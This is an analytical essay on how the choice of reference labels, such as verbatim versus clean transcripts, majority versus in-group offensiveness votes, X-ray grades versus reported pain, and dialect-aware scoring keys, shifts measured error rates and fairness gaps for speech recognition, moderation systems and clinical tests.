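Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran a similar test on other developers' systems. They scored 11 openly available models on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. Each sample had a verbatim transcript and an "intended" one, which leaves out the disfluencies. The four models below include the best on each reference and the two whose ranks changed most:

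| Model | WER, intended | Rank | WER, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 3 | 28.30% | 6 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |

Someone choosing software for a speech clinic by the verbatim scores would pick the CTC model, but four other models beat it on the intended scores. The other nine models moved by at most one place between the two rankings, and the three weakest were the same in both. The rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Toyin and colleagues call the instability in the rankings substantial, but for most models it was slight.

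The differences seem to come partly from how the models work. Canary and Whisper generate each piece of a transcript based partly on the text they have already produced, which favors fluent continuations. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model labels each short stretch of audio mainly by its sound, so it is more likely to keep a repeated syllable. NVIDIA's Transducer and CTC models were trained on the same data, yet the Transducer did better on the intended references and the CTC model did better on the verbatim ones. A system can therefore acquire a labeling convention from an engineering decision unrelated to transcription style.

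Many of the errors were errors under either reference. One speaker said "therapy" after several false starts, and the intended transcript reads "i had therapy". Canary, the best model on intended references, produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

This benchmark has no fluent speakers, so it cannot measure a fairness gap or a ΔEID. It adds evidence that the reference affects which system looks best for people who stutter, but an auditor would need a comparison group to tell whether the reference affects people who stutter more than fluent speakers.

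### What speakers want written down

Choi and colleagues treat verbatim transcription as the convention that fits speakers with aphasia, because clinicians and researchers use it. The speakers themselves may prefer clean text, as Mei and colleagues' six participants with aphasia did. A larger survey of people who stutter suggests a similar preference.

In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The adults who stutter generally rated intended transcripts as more useful than verbatim ones, while the pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts. The respondents were recruited through clinicians' professional networks and local communities, so they may not be typical. About 42% of those who stutter did not use voice-based AI tools.

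These preferences affect how one reads the AphasiaBank results, because the size of the hermeneutical gap depends on who defines a group's own norms. The distance between those norms and the clean references is considerable if clinicians define the norms, but zero if the speakers define them and want clean text. For those speakers, the most relevant figures would be the clean system's results on the clean references, where the gaps were 10.72 and 13.84 points. Choi and colleagues separate how to evaluate a system from what it should give its users, but someone who wants clean text has an obvious reason to want a test of how well a system produces it.

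Researchers working on stuttered speech already tend to aim for intended transcripts, though they often don't say so. Toyin, Apampa and their co-authors also reviewed 228 papers on stuttering technology. About 59% of the speech recognition papers targeted intended transcripts, and the reviewers could not tell which kind about 7% targeted.

Not everyone prefers clean text. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, designed transcription guidelines with eight people, seven of whom stutter, and decided that the guidelines had to support both clean and verbatim transcripts. Their notation puts repeated sounds in brackets, as in "[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare". Software can then produce two references from one careful transcript, deleting the bracketed part for the clean version or only the symbols for the verbatim one.

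Work by Tang and colleagues also suggests that a verbatim reference depends partly on the transcriber's judgement, not only on what the speaker said. They compared two sets of labels for 2,621 short podcast clips, one from trained annotators who, as far as is known, do not stutter, and one from researchers who do. The annotators marked a prolonged sound in 288 clips where the researchers marked none, while the reverse happened in only 35. One of the researchers said the annotators had followed rigid rules, so they counted any drawn-out sound as stuttering, even an "um" from someone who was thinking. A transcriber who wants to remove stuttering but keep a thoughtful "um" also has to judge which drawn-out sounds are stuttering.

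The relabeling prioritized clips on which the original annotators all agreed, yet it still changed over a quarter of the labels. Agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that people with a different experience of speech would hear the same thing. Experienced listeners can also disagree with each other. When two speech-language pathologists who specialize in stuttering labeled the same recording, one marked a prolonged sound in "working" and the other heard nothing unusual.

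### Languages without an agreed spelling

In many languages, transcribers who write down exactly what someone said must also choose how to spell it. Markl, Wallington and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic transcription and (de)standardisation*, asked residents of Langa, a township in Cape Town, to transcribe informal recordings in isiXhosa. Written isiXhosa has an official standard, but many speakers associate the standard with its colonial origins, and people in Langa often mix isiXhosa with English.

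One resident transcribed part of a recording as "nda Quarantiner for ifourteen days", and another transcribed the same part as "ndakhwaratina for fourteen days". If the first is the reference, the second has two substitutions and one deletion against five reference words, a WER of 60%. A script that removed fillers and repetitions would not change that figure, because neither transcript contains any.

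Markl and colleagues then showed alternative transcripts to five residents and asked which was best. The residents disagreed on most examples. One wanted to keep "kengok", a shortened form of "kengoku", because the speaker had used slang, while others considered the missing letter a mistake. One participant thought both the English and the isiXhosa spellings of "quarantine" were correct. Five people are too few to estimate how common each view is, but their reasons make it unlikely that the transcripts differ only because of carelessness.

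The study did not calculate a fairness gap, but any gap would probably disadvantage Langa speakers. A system that recognized every word in Langa could still have a high WER because of spelling, a problem that speakers of standard English would rarely face. Before attributing a gap between the two languages to the system, an auditor would have to measure how much two human transcripts differ in each language.

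### African American English

A difference between two transcripts may also mean that one transcriber misrepresented the speaker. African American English has its own grammatical rules. In "she be working", for instance, "be" means that she works regularly. A transcriber who changes this to "she's working" brings it closer to standard written English but changes the meaning.

Heuser and colleagues tried to separate such changes from differences in verbatim style. They compared six transcripts of about 10 hours of interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). Linguists who knew the dialect had made the original. The team ordered another three verbatim transcripts, one from Amberscript and two from Rev, and requested an African American accent specialist for one of the Rev transcripts. The last two were machine transcripts from Rev's verbatim system and Whisper.

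The human transcripts differed from each other by about 10% to 20% WER. The two from Rev were the closest, and the linguists' transcript and Amberscript's were the furthest apart. A machine's WER could change by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

To find out what the differences consisted of, the team wrote automatic tests for three categories:

- Verbatim style covers fillers, repetitions and false starts. It accounted for the largest share of the differences.
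- Dialect grammar covers 17 tests for features that distinguish African American English from standard American English. It came second.
- Reduced forms, such as "gonna" for "going to", accounted for very few.

Verbatim style mattered most in comparisons with Whisper, which fits the aphasia study, where Whisper scored better against clean references. Dialect grammar accounted for an unusually large share of the differences between Rev's system and the linguists' transcript. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers and its system both tend to standardize grammar. Rev's style guide told transcribers to follow "English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which gives little guidance when a speaker's grammar differs from what schools teach. But the tests classify differences by their form, so they cannot show whether a transcriber deliberately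 corrected a phrase or misheard it.

This study shows that the choice of reference can considerably change the measured error for speakers of African American English. Choi and colleagues cite it as showing that transcription style, not the recognition of sounds, drives substantial measured disparities for these speakers. The study cannot support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group with which to measure a racial gap and did not estimate how much of any system's error came from misrecognized sounds. Five of its seven authors worked at Rev, whose transcripts and system it examined.

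### How much of the racial gap could be convention

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported an average gap of 16 points between Black and white speakers. The systems they tested are now out of date, but the study remains the best-known audit of its kind. Its references for Black speakers were the linguists' transcripts from CORAAL, and those for white speakers came from a separate interview collection. Differences in how the two projects transcribed speech could have affected the result.

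Transcription conventions are unlikely to account for most of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found between Black and white speakers. The shift of about 5 points that Heuser and colleagues found on CORAAL recordings is less than a third of that gap, although they tested other systems and the references for white speakers might shift too. Koenecke and colleagues also compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and the gap was about as large. Conventions about fillers or grammar can explain little of a gap that remains when the words are identical.

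Human transcribers also have trouble with African American English. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues played recorded sentences in the dialect to court reporters in Philadelphia and compared the transcriptions with what the speakers had said. Court reporters must be 95% or 98% accurate to be certified. In this test they averaged 82.9%, and their errors changed the content in 31% of 2,241 transcriptions, according to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019).

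A strict reference could explain part of that shortfall, for example by counting it as an error when a reporter tidied up the grammar without changing the meaning. But Jones writes on his website, Language Jones, in an account also titled *Testifying While Black*, that no reporter reached 95% under any definition of accuracy. Some transcriptions would be wrong under any convention. According to Pulse Uganda's *Speaking black dialect in courtrooms can have striking consequences*, one reporter transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood", which means that he is not usually there, as "We going to be in this neighborhood".

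The study compared reporters with a certification standard, not with their own performance on other dialects. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared the performance of private transcription services across dialects. Both human and AI transcription contained more mistakes for Black English than for standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured meaning in legally relevant ways. Mistakes that affect meaning are hard to attribute to transcription style.

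Recordings of people reading aloud are another way to limit the role of convention, because the script fixes the words in advance. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of them read from a script. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

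Using the worst accent in each set makes the gap look somewhat larger than it would for a typical accent. Scripts also don't entirely remove the effect of transcription conventions. If a reader stumbles and repeats a word, a system that writes down the repetition gets an extra error because the repetition isn't in the script. Even so, a difference in transcription style could hardly produce a gap of 26 points on read sentences. Some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. Conventions may contribute to the difference between those two figures, but spontaneous speech is also harder to recognize. Separating the two effects would take several reference transcripts of the same unscripted recordings.

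## Measurements from offensive-language labels

Auditors of moderation software usually take their reference labels from a vote, in which several raters judge whether a post is offensive and the most common answer counts as correct. Different labels for the same post can reflect different views of whether the author did anything wrong, whereas two transcripts of a recording may differ only in style. The result of an audit therefore depends on who the raters are and what they know about the author.

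### How a vote becomes a reference label

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, explain that most datasets contain only the majority label. A post that three of five raters found offensive then looks the same as one that all five found offensive.

A majority vote can also give a minority less influence than its size suggests. Suppose one rater in five belongs to a community, and everyone in it finds a certain greeting harmless while everyone else finds it offensive. If you draw five raters at random for each post, community members will be the majority for only about 6% of posts with that greeting. The other 94% will get the label "offensive".

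In a hypothetical sample of 100 posts from this community, the majority vote labels 60 offensive and 40 harmless. Raters from the community agree that the 40 are harmless, but they consider only 30 of the other 60 offensive.

Two filters behave identically on the undisputed posts, each flagging 4 of the 40 harmless posts and 28 of the 30 that everyone finds offensive. Of the 30 disputed posts, the strict filter flags 28 and the lenient filter flags 2.

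| Filter | Reference labels | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Majority | 4/40 = 10% | 56/60 = 93% |
| Strict | In-group | 32/70 = 46% | 28/30 = 93% |
| Lenient | Majority | 4/40 = 10% | 30/60 = 50% |
| Lenient | In-group | 6/70 = 9% | 28/30 = 93% |

Suppose that for a second group, whose labels nobody disputes, both filters have a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 93%. With majority labels, the strict filter satisfies equalized odds exactly, while the lenient one seems to miss half of the first group's offensive posts. With in-group labels, the lenient filter treats the groups almost equally, while the strict one's false positive rates for the two groups differ by 36 percentage points.

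### Tweets in African American English

The best-known measurements of this problem come from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which used two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. One had about 25,000 tweets with at least three raters each, and the other had about 100,000 with five. The team estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on each collection.

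Among tweets that the raters had not labeled offensive, the first classifier wrongly labeled as "offensive" 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in what the paper calls white-aligned English. The second wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as "abusive".

On other measures, the same classifiers did better on African American English. The first classifier's overall accuracy was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for white-aligned English. It also mislabeled offensive tweets as inoffensive more often when they were in white-aligned English. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served speakers of African American English better.

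The classifier's accuracy on the African American English tweets can be high because raters labeled almost all of them offensive. The classifier made mistakes on 5.7% of these tweets, so it wrongly flagged at most 5.7%. The wrongly flagged tweets were 46.3% of those not labeled offensive, so at most 12% of all the tweets lacked the label and at least 88% had it. The share is this high partly because the collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. If speakers of the dialect consider many of the tweets with the label harmless, the false positive rate against their labels would probably be even higher than 46.3%, because the classifier flagged nearly all of those tweets.

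The pattern extended beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets and found a bias against African American English in all five cases.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters would choose different labels if they knew more about the author. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with instructions to treat that as a clue to the author's race. A third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

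| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the declines were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and 75% of the workers were white. Even so, adding a line of context changed the labels considerably while the posts and questions stayed the same.

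### Which raters agree with the majority

If a majority vote favors some groups of raters, those raters' labels should match the majority label more often than other raters' labels do. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this on datasets of hate speech, emotion and sentiment. They measured each rater's agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3.

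Only the sentiment dataset, with 1,481 raters, recorded its raters' demographics. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters had 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or political affiliation.

The racial difference is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). It also concerns whether a text is positive or negative, not whether it is offensive. The result therefore supports the modest claim that a majority label can represent one group's judgements slightly better than another's.

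### Reclaimed slurs

Much larger differences appear with reclaimed slurs, words that outsiders have used as insults and that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and inserted various LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer raters shared the work of judging whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and if its author did not. They labeled 15.5% of posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

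Language models then judged the posts without any information about the author. Only 18% of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful according to the reference labels for an in-group author, compared with at least 78% according to the labels for an outsider. Telling the models that the author belonged to the group and giving them worked examples helped, but even then no more than 40% of any model's flags were correct.

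Part of the difference between 15.5% and 82.4% comes from the instructions. The definition of harm listed nine criteria that applied only to outsiders, such as using a slur pejoratively, and two that applied to everyone. Another labeling convention might have produced a smaller difference. The team also chose tweets that an existing classifier had scored as highly toxic, so the models' error rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts.

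Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities a similar pair of questions about 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Black raters judged posts containing the n-word, LGBTQIA+ raters the f-word, and women the b-word. The team compared the share of raters who would report each post as hate speech with the score from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool that its makers have since deprecated. The table gives the average difference between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1:

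| Slur | If the author is in the group | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

An auditor who assumed in-group authors would find that Perspective fitted Black raters' judgements worst, while one who assumed outsiders would find that it fitted those judgements best. The same raters gave both sets of labels, so the assumption about the author explains why the fairness verdict reverses. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, which suits posts by outsiders much better than posts by Black users.

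In the same study, Chance and colleagues warn against treating any community as having one opinion. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Each slur had only six to nine raters, recruited through AI research networks, so other members of these communities might answer differently.

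### More recent models

Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*, 2026) used those 300 posts to test four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems. The reference label was the raters' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the author was in-group. Kappa between the systems and the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and was highest for the b-word and negative for nearly every system on the n-word. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 and are well behind today's best.

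Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. But the raters also agreed least about whether the n-word was reclaimed in a given post, with an alpha of −0.025, compared with 0.211 for the b-word. If raters agree no better than chance, another panel would often produce a different majority label, and even an excellent system could not reliably match the labels. Some of the difference in system performance between communities may therefore come from unreliable labels.

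*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. A model agreed less with the reference labels in France than in two other countries, and the paper attributes this mainly to disagreement between the French raters rather than a weakness of the model.

Other results from Chance and Chang depend less on the labels. WildGuard, a system designed to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it hardly distinguished between them. ShieldGemma seemed to improve when the researchers added a sentence to its policy that allowed reclaimed language. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the change lowered its estimated likelihood of a violation for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. This general leniency brought its results closer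 to these reference labels without making it better at telling the two uses apart.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset, compares insiders' and outsiders' labels directly. In it, 828 American raters judged 6,822 posts about eight groups, with three raters from the targeted group and three from outside it for each post. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to give higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Replacing outsiders' labels with insiders' would therefore reduce the number of posts labelled toxic for some groups and increase it for others.

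Existing moderation systems averaged 63.6% accuracy against the in-group labels. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so never flagging anything would have scored almost as well, at roughly 60%. The choice of reference labels cannot explain all of the error. If the test posts resemble the rest, 27.5% of them are disputed, so switching to outsiders' labels could lower the average error from 36.4% to about 9% at best.

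In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in these studies, and smaller models trained on these labels had fairly similar overall scores. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed implied sexism and prescriptions about how women should behave. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism reduced its excess flags but did not eliminate them.

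The models performed worse on Egyptian Arabic, and the gap was clearest among the large language models. The proportions of sexist and disputed comments did not fully explain this gap. The cause could be a weakness in the models or a difference in the raters' standards. No comment had raters from two countries, so the data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of error rate can matter as much as the choice of raters. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on pairs of hateful and harmless posts with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished hateful from harmless posts less well than an individual native speaker did. When the researchers counted only false positives, some of the languages a system handled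 worst appeared to be the most fairly treated. A system that recognizes little in a language may flag few posts, so it produces few false positives but leaves that language's speakers unprotected.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

A skeptic could object that many of these labels are not legitimate alternatives. An outsider may be prejudiced, an insider may excuse a friend's abuse, and either may click through the task without reading. If so, the auditor should discard those labels rather than count them as another reference.

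There is good evidence that some labels reflect prejudice. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as racist. The raters' race did not affect their ratings of those posts. An auditor who selected raters only by race might therefore keep the prejudiced labels.

Carelessness and chance also account for some disagreement, possibly a lot. Imagine that all raters come from one population and each gives a post its prevailing label four times out of five. A panel of three will reach that label by majority 89.6% of the time, so two such panels will disagree on

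2 × 0.896 × 0.104 = 18.6%

of posts. By comparison, insiders and outsiders in *ModelCitizens* disagreed on 27.5%. Those raters used a five-point scale, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that noise could produce a large part of that figure. An auditor could check by splitting the raters of one community into two panels and measuring how often they disagree with each other.

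However, noise does not explain the direction of the disagreements. Two panels from the same population would each be stricter about equally often. Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' ratings, and which side was stricter depended on the group the post was about. Random errors also would not explain why Sap and colleagues' raters became more lenient when they learned about a post's author.

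Evidence from other tasks suggests that slips and stable differences usually occur together. Chew and colleagues found both, along with an effect of difficult items, in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite an earlier study of the same kind of task in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

Raters can agree closely without labeling carefully. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes data workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they could lose pay for dissenting. To distinguish prejudice, carelessness and real differences of view, an auditor needs the individual labels and some information about the raters, which a majority label leaves out.

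### One word with one enforced meaning

A moderation policy can enforce a single reference label even when no raters vote. Until 2024, Meta removed any post that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for someone on its list of people it considers dangerous, including terrorists. The company translated the word as "martyr" and presumed that it always expressed praise.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explains in its opinion *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) that people also use the word for victims of violence or natural disasters and for those who die serving their country. Journalists use it in neutral reports, and in some communities it is a given name. Meta normally allowed posts that reported on, condemned or neutrally discussed people on its list, but it did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed". The company told the Board that the word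 probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

A news report may call a listed person "shaheed" without praising him. If a moderator removed the report, an audit with reference labels based on the policy would record a correct removal, while one with labels based on the author's intent would record a false positive. These false positives would fall mainly on speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word. Meta admitted to the Board that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that was not meant as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers. The opinion establishes the direction of the disparity but not its size, because it does not estimate how many posts were affected.

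Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. Some commenters feared that a looser rule would normalize terrorist groups. The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word as a violation by itself. It said Meta should remove posts containing the word only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, which could be an image of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. It said the exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion should apply even to those posts.

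Meta later wrote, in *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"*, that its initial assessment supported this approach. According to Meta, removing posts only when the word appeared with those signals or other violations still caught the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately restricting speech.

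## Measurements from medical targets and language tests

Clinical scales and test answer keys also define in advance what counts as correct. Researchers can often check them against something else, such as the pain a patient reports or a separate diagnosis. They can then assess how well an alternative reference measures what it is meant to measure, as well as how it changes the gap between groups.

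### Knee X-rays and pain

Doctors usually judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray. The standard scale is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Kellgren and Lawrence published it in 1957 and developed it in white British populations. Later studies in the United States found that Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One possible explanation is that stress, isolation or other causes outside the knee make the same damage hurt more. Another is that the grade misses some of the damage.

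*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study an attempt by Pierson and colleagues (2021) to decide between these explanations. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other visible features, but only to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. The main reference label was the patient's own report.

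The data came from 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The network learned from 2,877 of them, 17% of whom were Black, and the team tested it on the other 1,295. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse on average than the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To find out how much of this difference a measure of severity could explain, the team fitted the equation

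pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × (severity)

Here b is the racial gap among patients with the same measured severity. If a severity measure captures the cause of the extra pain, b should shrink towards zero.

| Severity measure | Remaining gap | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

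The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares are 3% to 16% and 33% to 56%, so the shares differ by much more than chance would explain.

Suppose software reproduces the radiologists' grades perfectly. An auditor who used those grades as the reference would find no errors for any group, but one who used reported pain would find that estimates based on the same grades understate Black patients' pain by almost 10 points relative to other patients'.

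The network could have narrowed the gap by recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients, without detecting anything about their knees. But it predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, and it remained predictive after the team controlled for race and socioeconomic status. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those for whom the network predicted more pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. These results make race recognition an unlikely explanation, although the team could not identify which features of the knee the network used.

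The team also separated the effect of the new reference from the effect of who was in the training data. A network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average. Changing the target therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, and including them roughly doubled the share of the gap explained.

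Pain is a poor reference for some purposes, such as studying how joints deteriorate, because some people with visible joint damage feel little or no pain. The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. More than half of the racial gap also remained, and this remainder could come from causes outside the knee or from damage that X-rays do not show.

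The choice could affect who gets a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that requires both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. When a grade of 3 or more counted as severe osteoarthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified, compared with 22% when the team used the network's score instead. Both versions classified the same number of knees as severe, so the increase came from ranking patients differently, not from a more lenient standard. The team had no data on how surgeons decide and did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

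### Answer keys for children's language tests

Some language tests offer a more lenient standard for speakers of certain dialects. Clinicians use these tests to find children with a developmental language disorder, a difficulty with language that has no known medical cause. These children often leave out grammatical endings, as in "yesterday he walk". In African American English, "he walk" can be grammatical, so a test that counts it as an error may suggest a disorder in a child who simply speaks the dialect. To avoid this, many tests recommend a modified scoring key that gives credit for forms in the child's dialect.

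These tests involve two kinds of reference label. The answer key determines whether each answer is correct, and a separate diagnosis determines whether the child has a disorder. The standard and modified keys can each be accurate about the grammar of the dialect they describe, but researchers can use the diagnosis to find out which key correctly identifies the children who have a disorder.

*Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English* (Oetting, Berry and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with 106 kindergartners in rural Louisiana. Seventy spoke African American English and 36 spoke Southern White English, which also allows nonstandard forms, but fewer. Half of each group had specific language impairment, an older term for a developmental language disorder in children with typical nonverbal intelligence. The children watched short videos and described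 what happened. In one item the examiner said that a man doesn't glue a square or a triangle, and the expected answer was "He glues a circle."

The team scored the same answers with three keys:

- The standard key accepted only mainstream forms, such as "the bears were touching".
- The modified key also accepted dialect forms such as "the bears was touching", as well as missing verbs and endings. The only remaining errors were answers that did not call for the target form at all, such as "I like to brush horses".
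- The "strategic" key accepted "the bears was touching" but gave no credit for missing verbs and endings. It left answers like "I like to brush horses" out of the calculation.

This table gives the average score for each group of children:

| Key | African American English, disorder | African American English, no disorder | Southern White English, disorder | Southern White English, no disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
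| Standard | 29% | 54% | 36% | 82% |
| Modified | 91% | 95% | 86% | 97% |
| Strategic | 43% | 71% | 48% | 91% |

Among children without a disorder, speakers of African American English scored 28 points lower than speakers of Southern White English on the standard key and only 2 points lower on the modified one. An auditor who looked only at this gap would miss that, within African American English, the modified key also reduced the difference between children with and without a disorder from 25 points to 4. Speakers of the dialect often leave out endings, and those with a disorder do so even more often, so a key that gives credit for every missing ending removes much of the evidence clinicians need.

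Hendricks and Adlof found a similar problem with a commercial test, the fourth edition of the Clinical Evaluation of Language Fundamentals (CELF-4). In *Language assessment with children who speak nonmainstream dialects* (2017), they tested 299 second graders and scored the answers with and without the recommended changes for African American English. The modified scoring raised the scores of children who spoke the dialect. It also made the results less informative, because a low score raised the odds of a disorder by less than it did under standard scoring, and a high score lowered them by less.

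The next table shows the resulting errors. "Wrongly identified" is the false positive rate, and "missed" is the share of children with a disorder whom the test classified as typical. Oetting and colleagues report the CELF-4 figures for 77 speakers of African American English. Each cutoff is the number of standard deviations (SD) below the average at which a score suggests a disorder.

| Test and cutoff | Key | Wrongly identified | Missed |
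|---|---|---|---|
| Video task, best cutoff for each key | Standard | 32% | 19% |
| | Modified | 19% | 49% |
| | Strategic | 23% | 28% |
| CELF-4, 1 SD | Standard | 52% | 12% |
| | Modified | 37% | 37% |
| CELF-4, 1.5 SD | Standard | 33% | 24% |
| | Modified | 27% | 47% |

In the video task, switching from the standard key to the modified one would prevent seven of the 53 typical children from being misdiagnosed, but it would also miss 16 more of the 53 children with a disorder.

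The CELF-4 figures suggest that a lower cutoff can work better than a more permissive key. With the standard key and a cutoff of 1.5 SD, the test wrongly identified 33% of typical children as having a disorder and missed 24% of those who had one. With the modified key and a cutoff of 1 SD, both error rates were 37%. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample had only 77 children, but the comparison shows why a clinician should not assume that a permissive key corrects bias without drawbacks.

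Which key makes the fewest mistakes overall depends on how common language disorders are. Half of the Louisiana children had a disorder because the researchers chose the sample that way. In a group of 100 children, ten of whom had a disorder, the error rates from the video task would give different results. The standard key would wrongly identify about 29 children as having a disorder and miss two who had one, the modified key would wrongly identify 17 and miss five, and the strategic key would wrongly identify about 21 and miss three. The modified key would make the fewest mistakes in total, but it would miss half of the children who needed help. To choose between the keys, a school would have to weigh the harm of an unnecessary diagnosis against that of an untreated disorder.

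The strategic key did not make the test equally accurate for both dialects, even when Oetting and colleagues gave each dialect its own cutoff on the past-tense questions. The test then missed a similar share of children with a disorder in both groups, 29% and 28%. But it wrongly identified 29% of typical speakers of African American English as having a disorder, and none of the 18 typical speakers of Southern White English.

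Separate cutoffs may still be better than a single one. In a later study of children's speech during play, *Marking of Tense and Agreement in Language Samples by Children*, Oetting and colleagues again obtained the most accurate results with a separate cutoff for each dialect. They point out that some tests of speech and language already have separate norms for boys and girls.

A key can also accept only some dialect forms. When the Louisiana children repeated sentences, the researchers gave credit for only three dialect forms: "is" for "are", "was" for "were", and a missing "-s" on a verb. Earlier studies had found that the use of these forms varied by dialect but not consistently by disorder. Among speakers of African American English, this method wrongly identified 14% of typical children as having a disorder and missed 11% or 23% of those who had one, depending on the statistical analysis.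 Repeating sentences is a different task from describing videos, so the key may not be the only reason for the better results.

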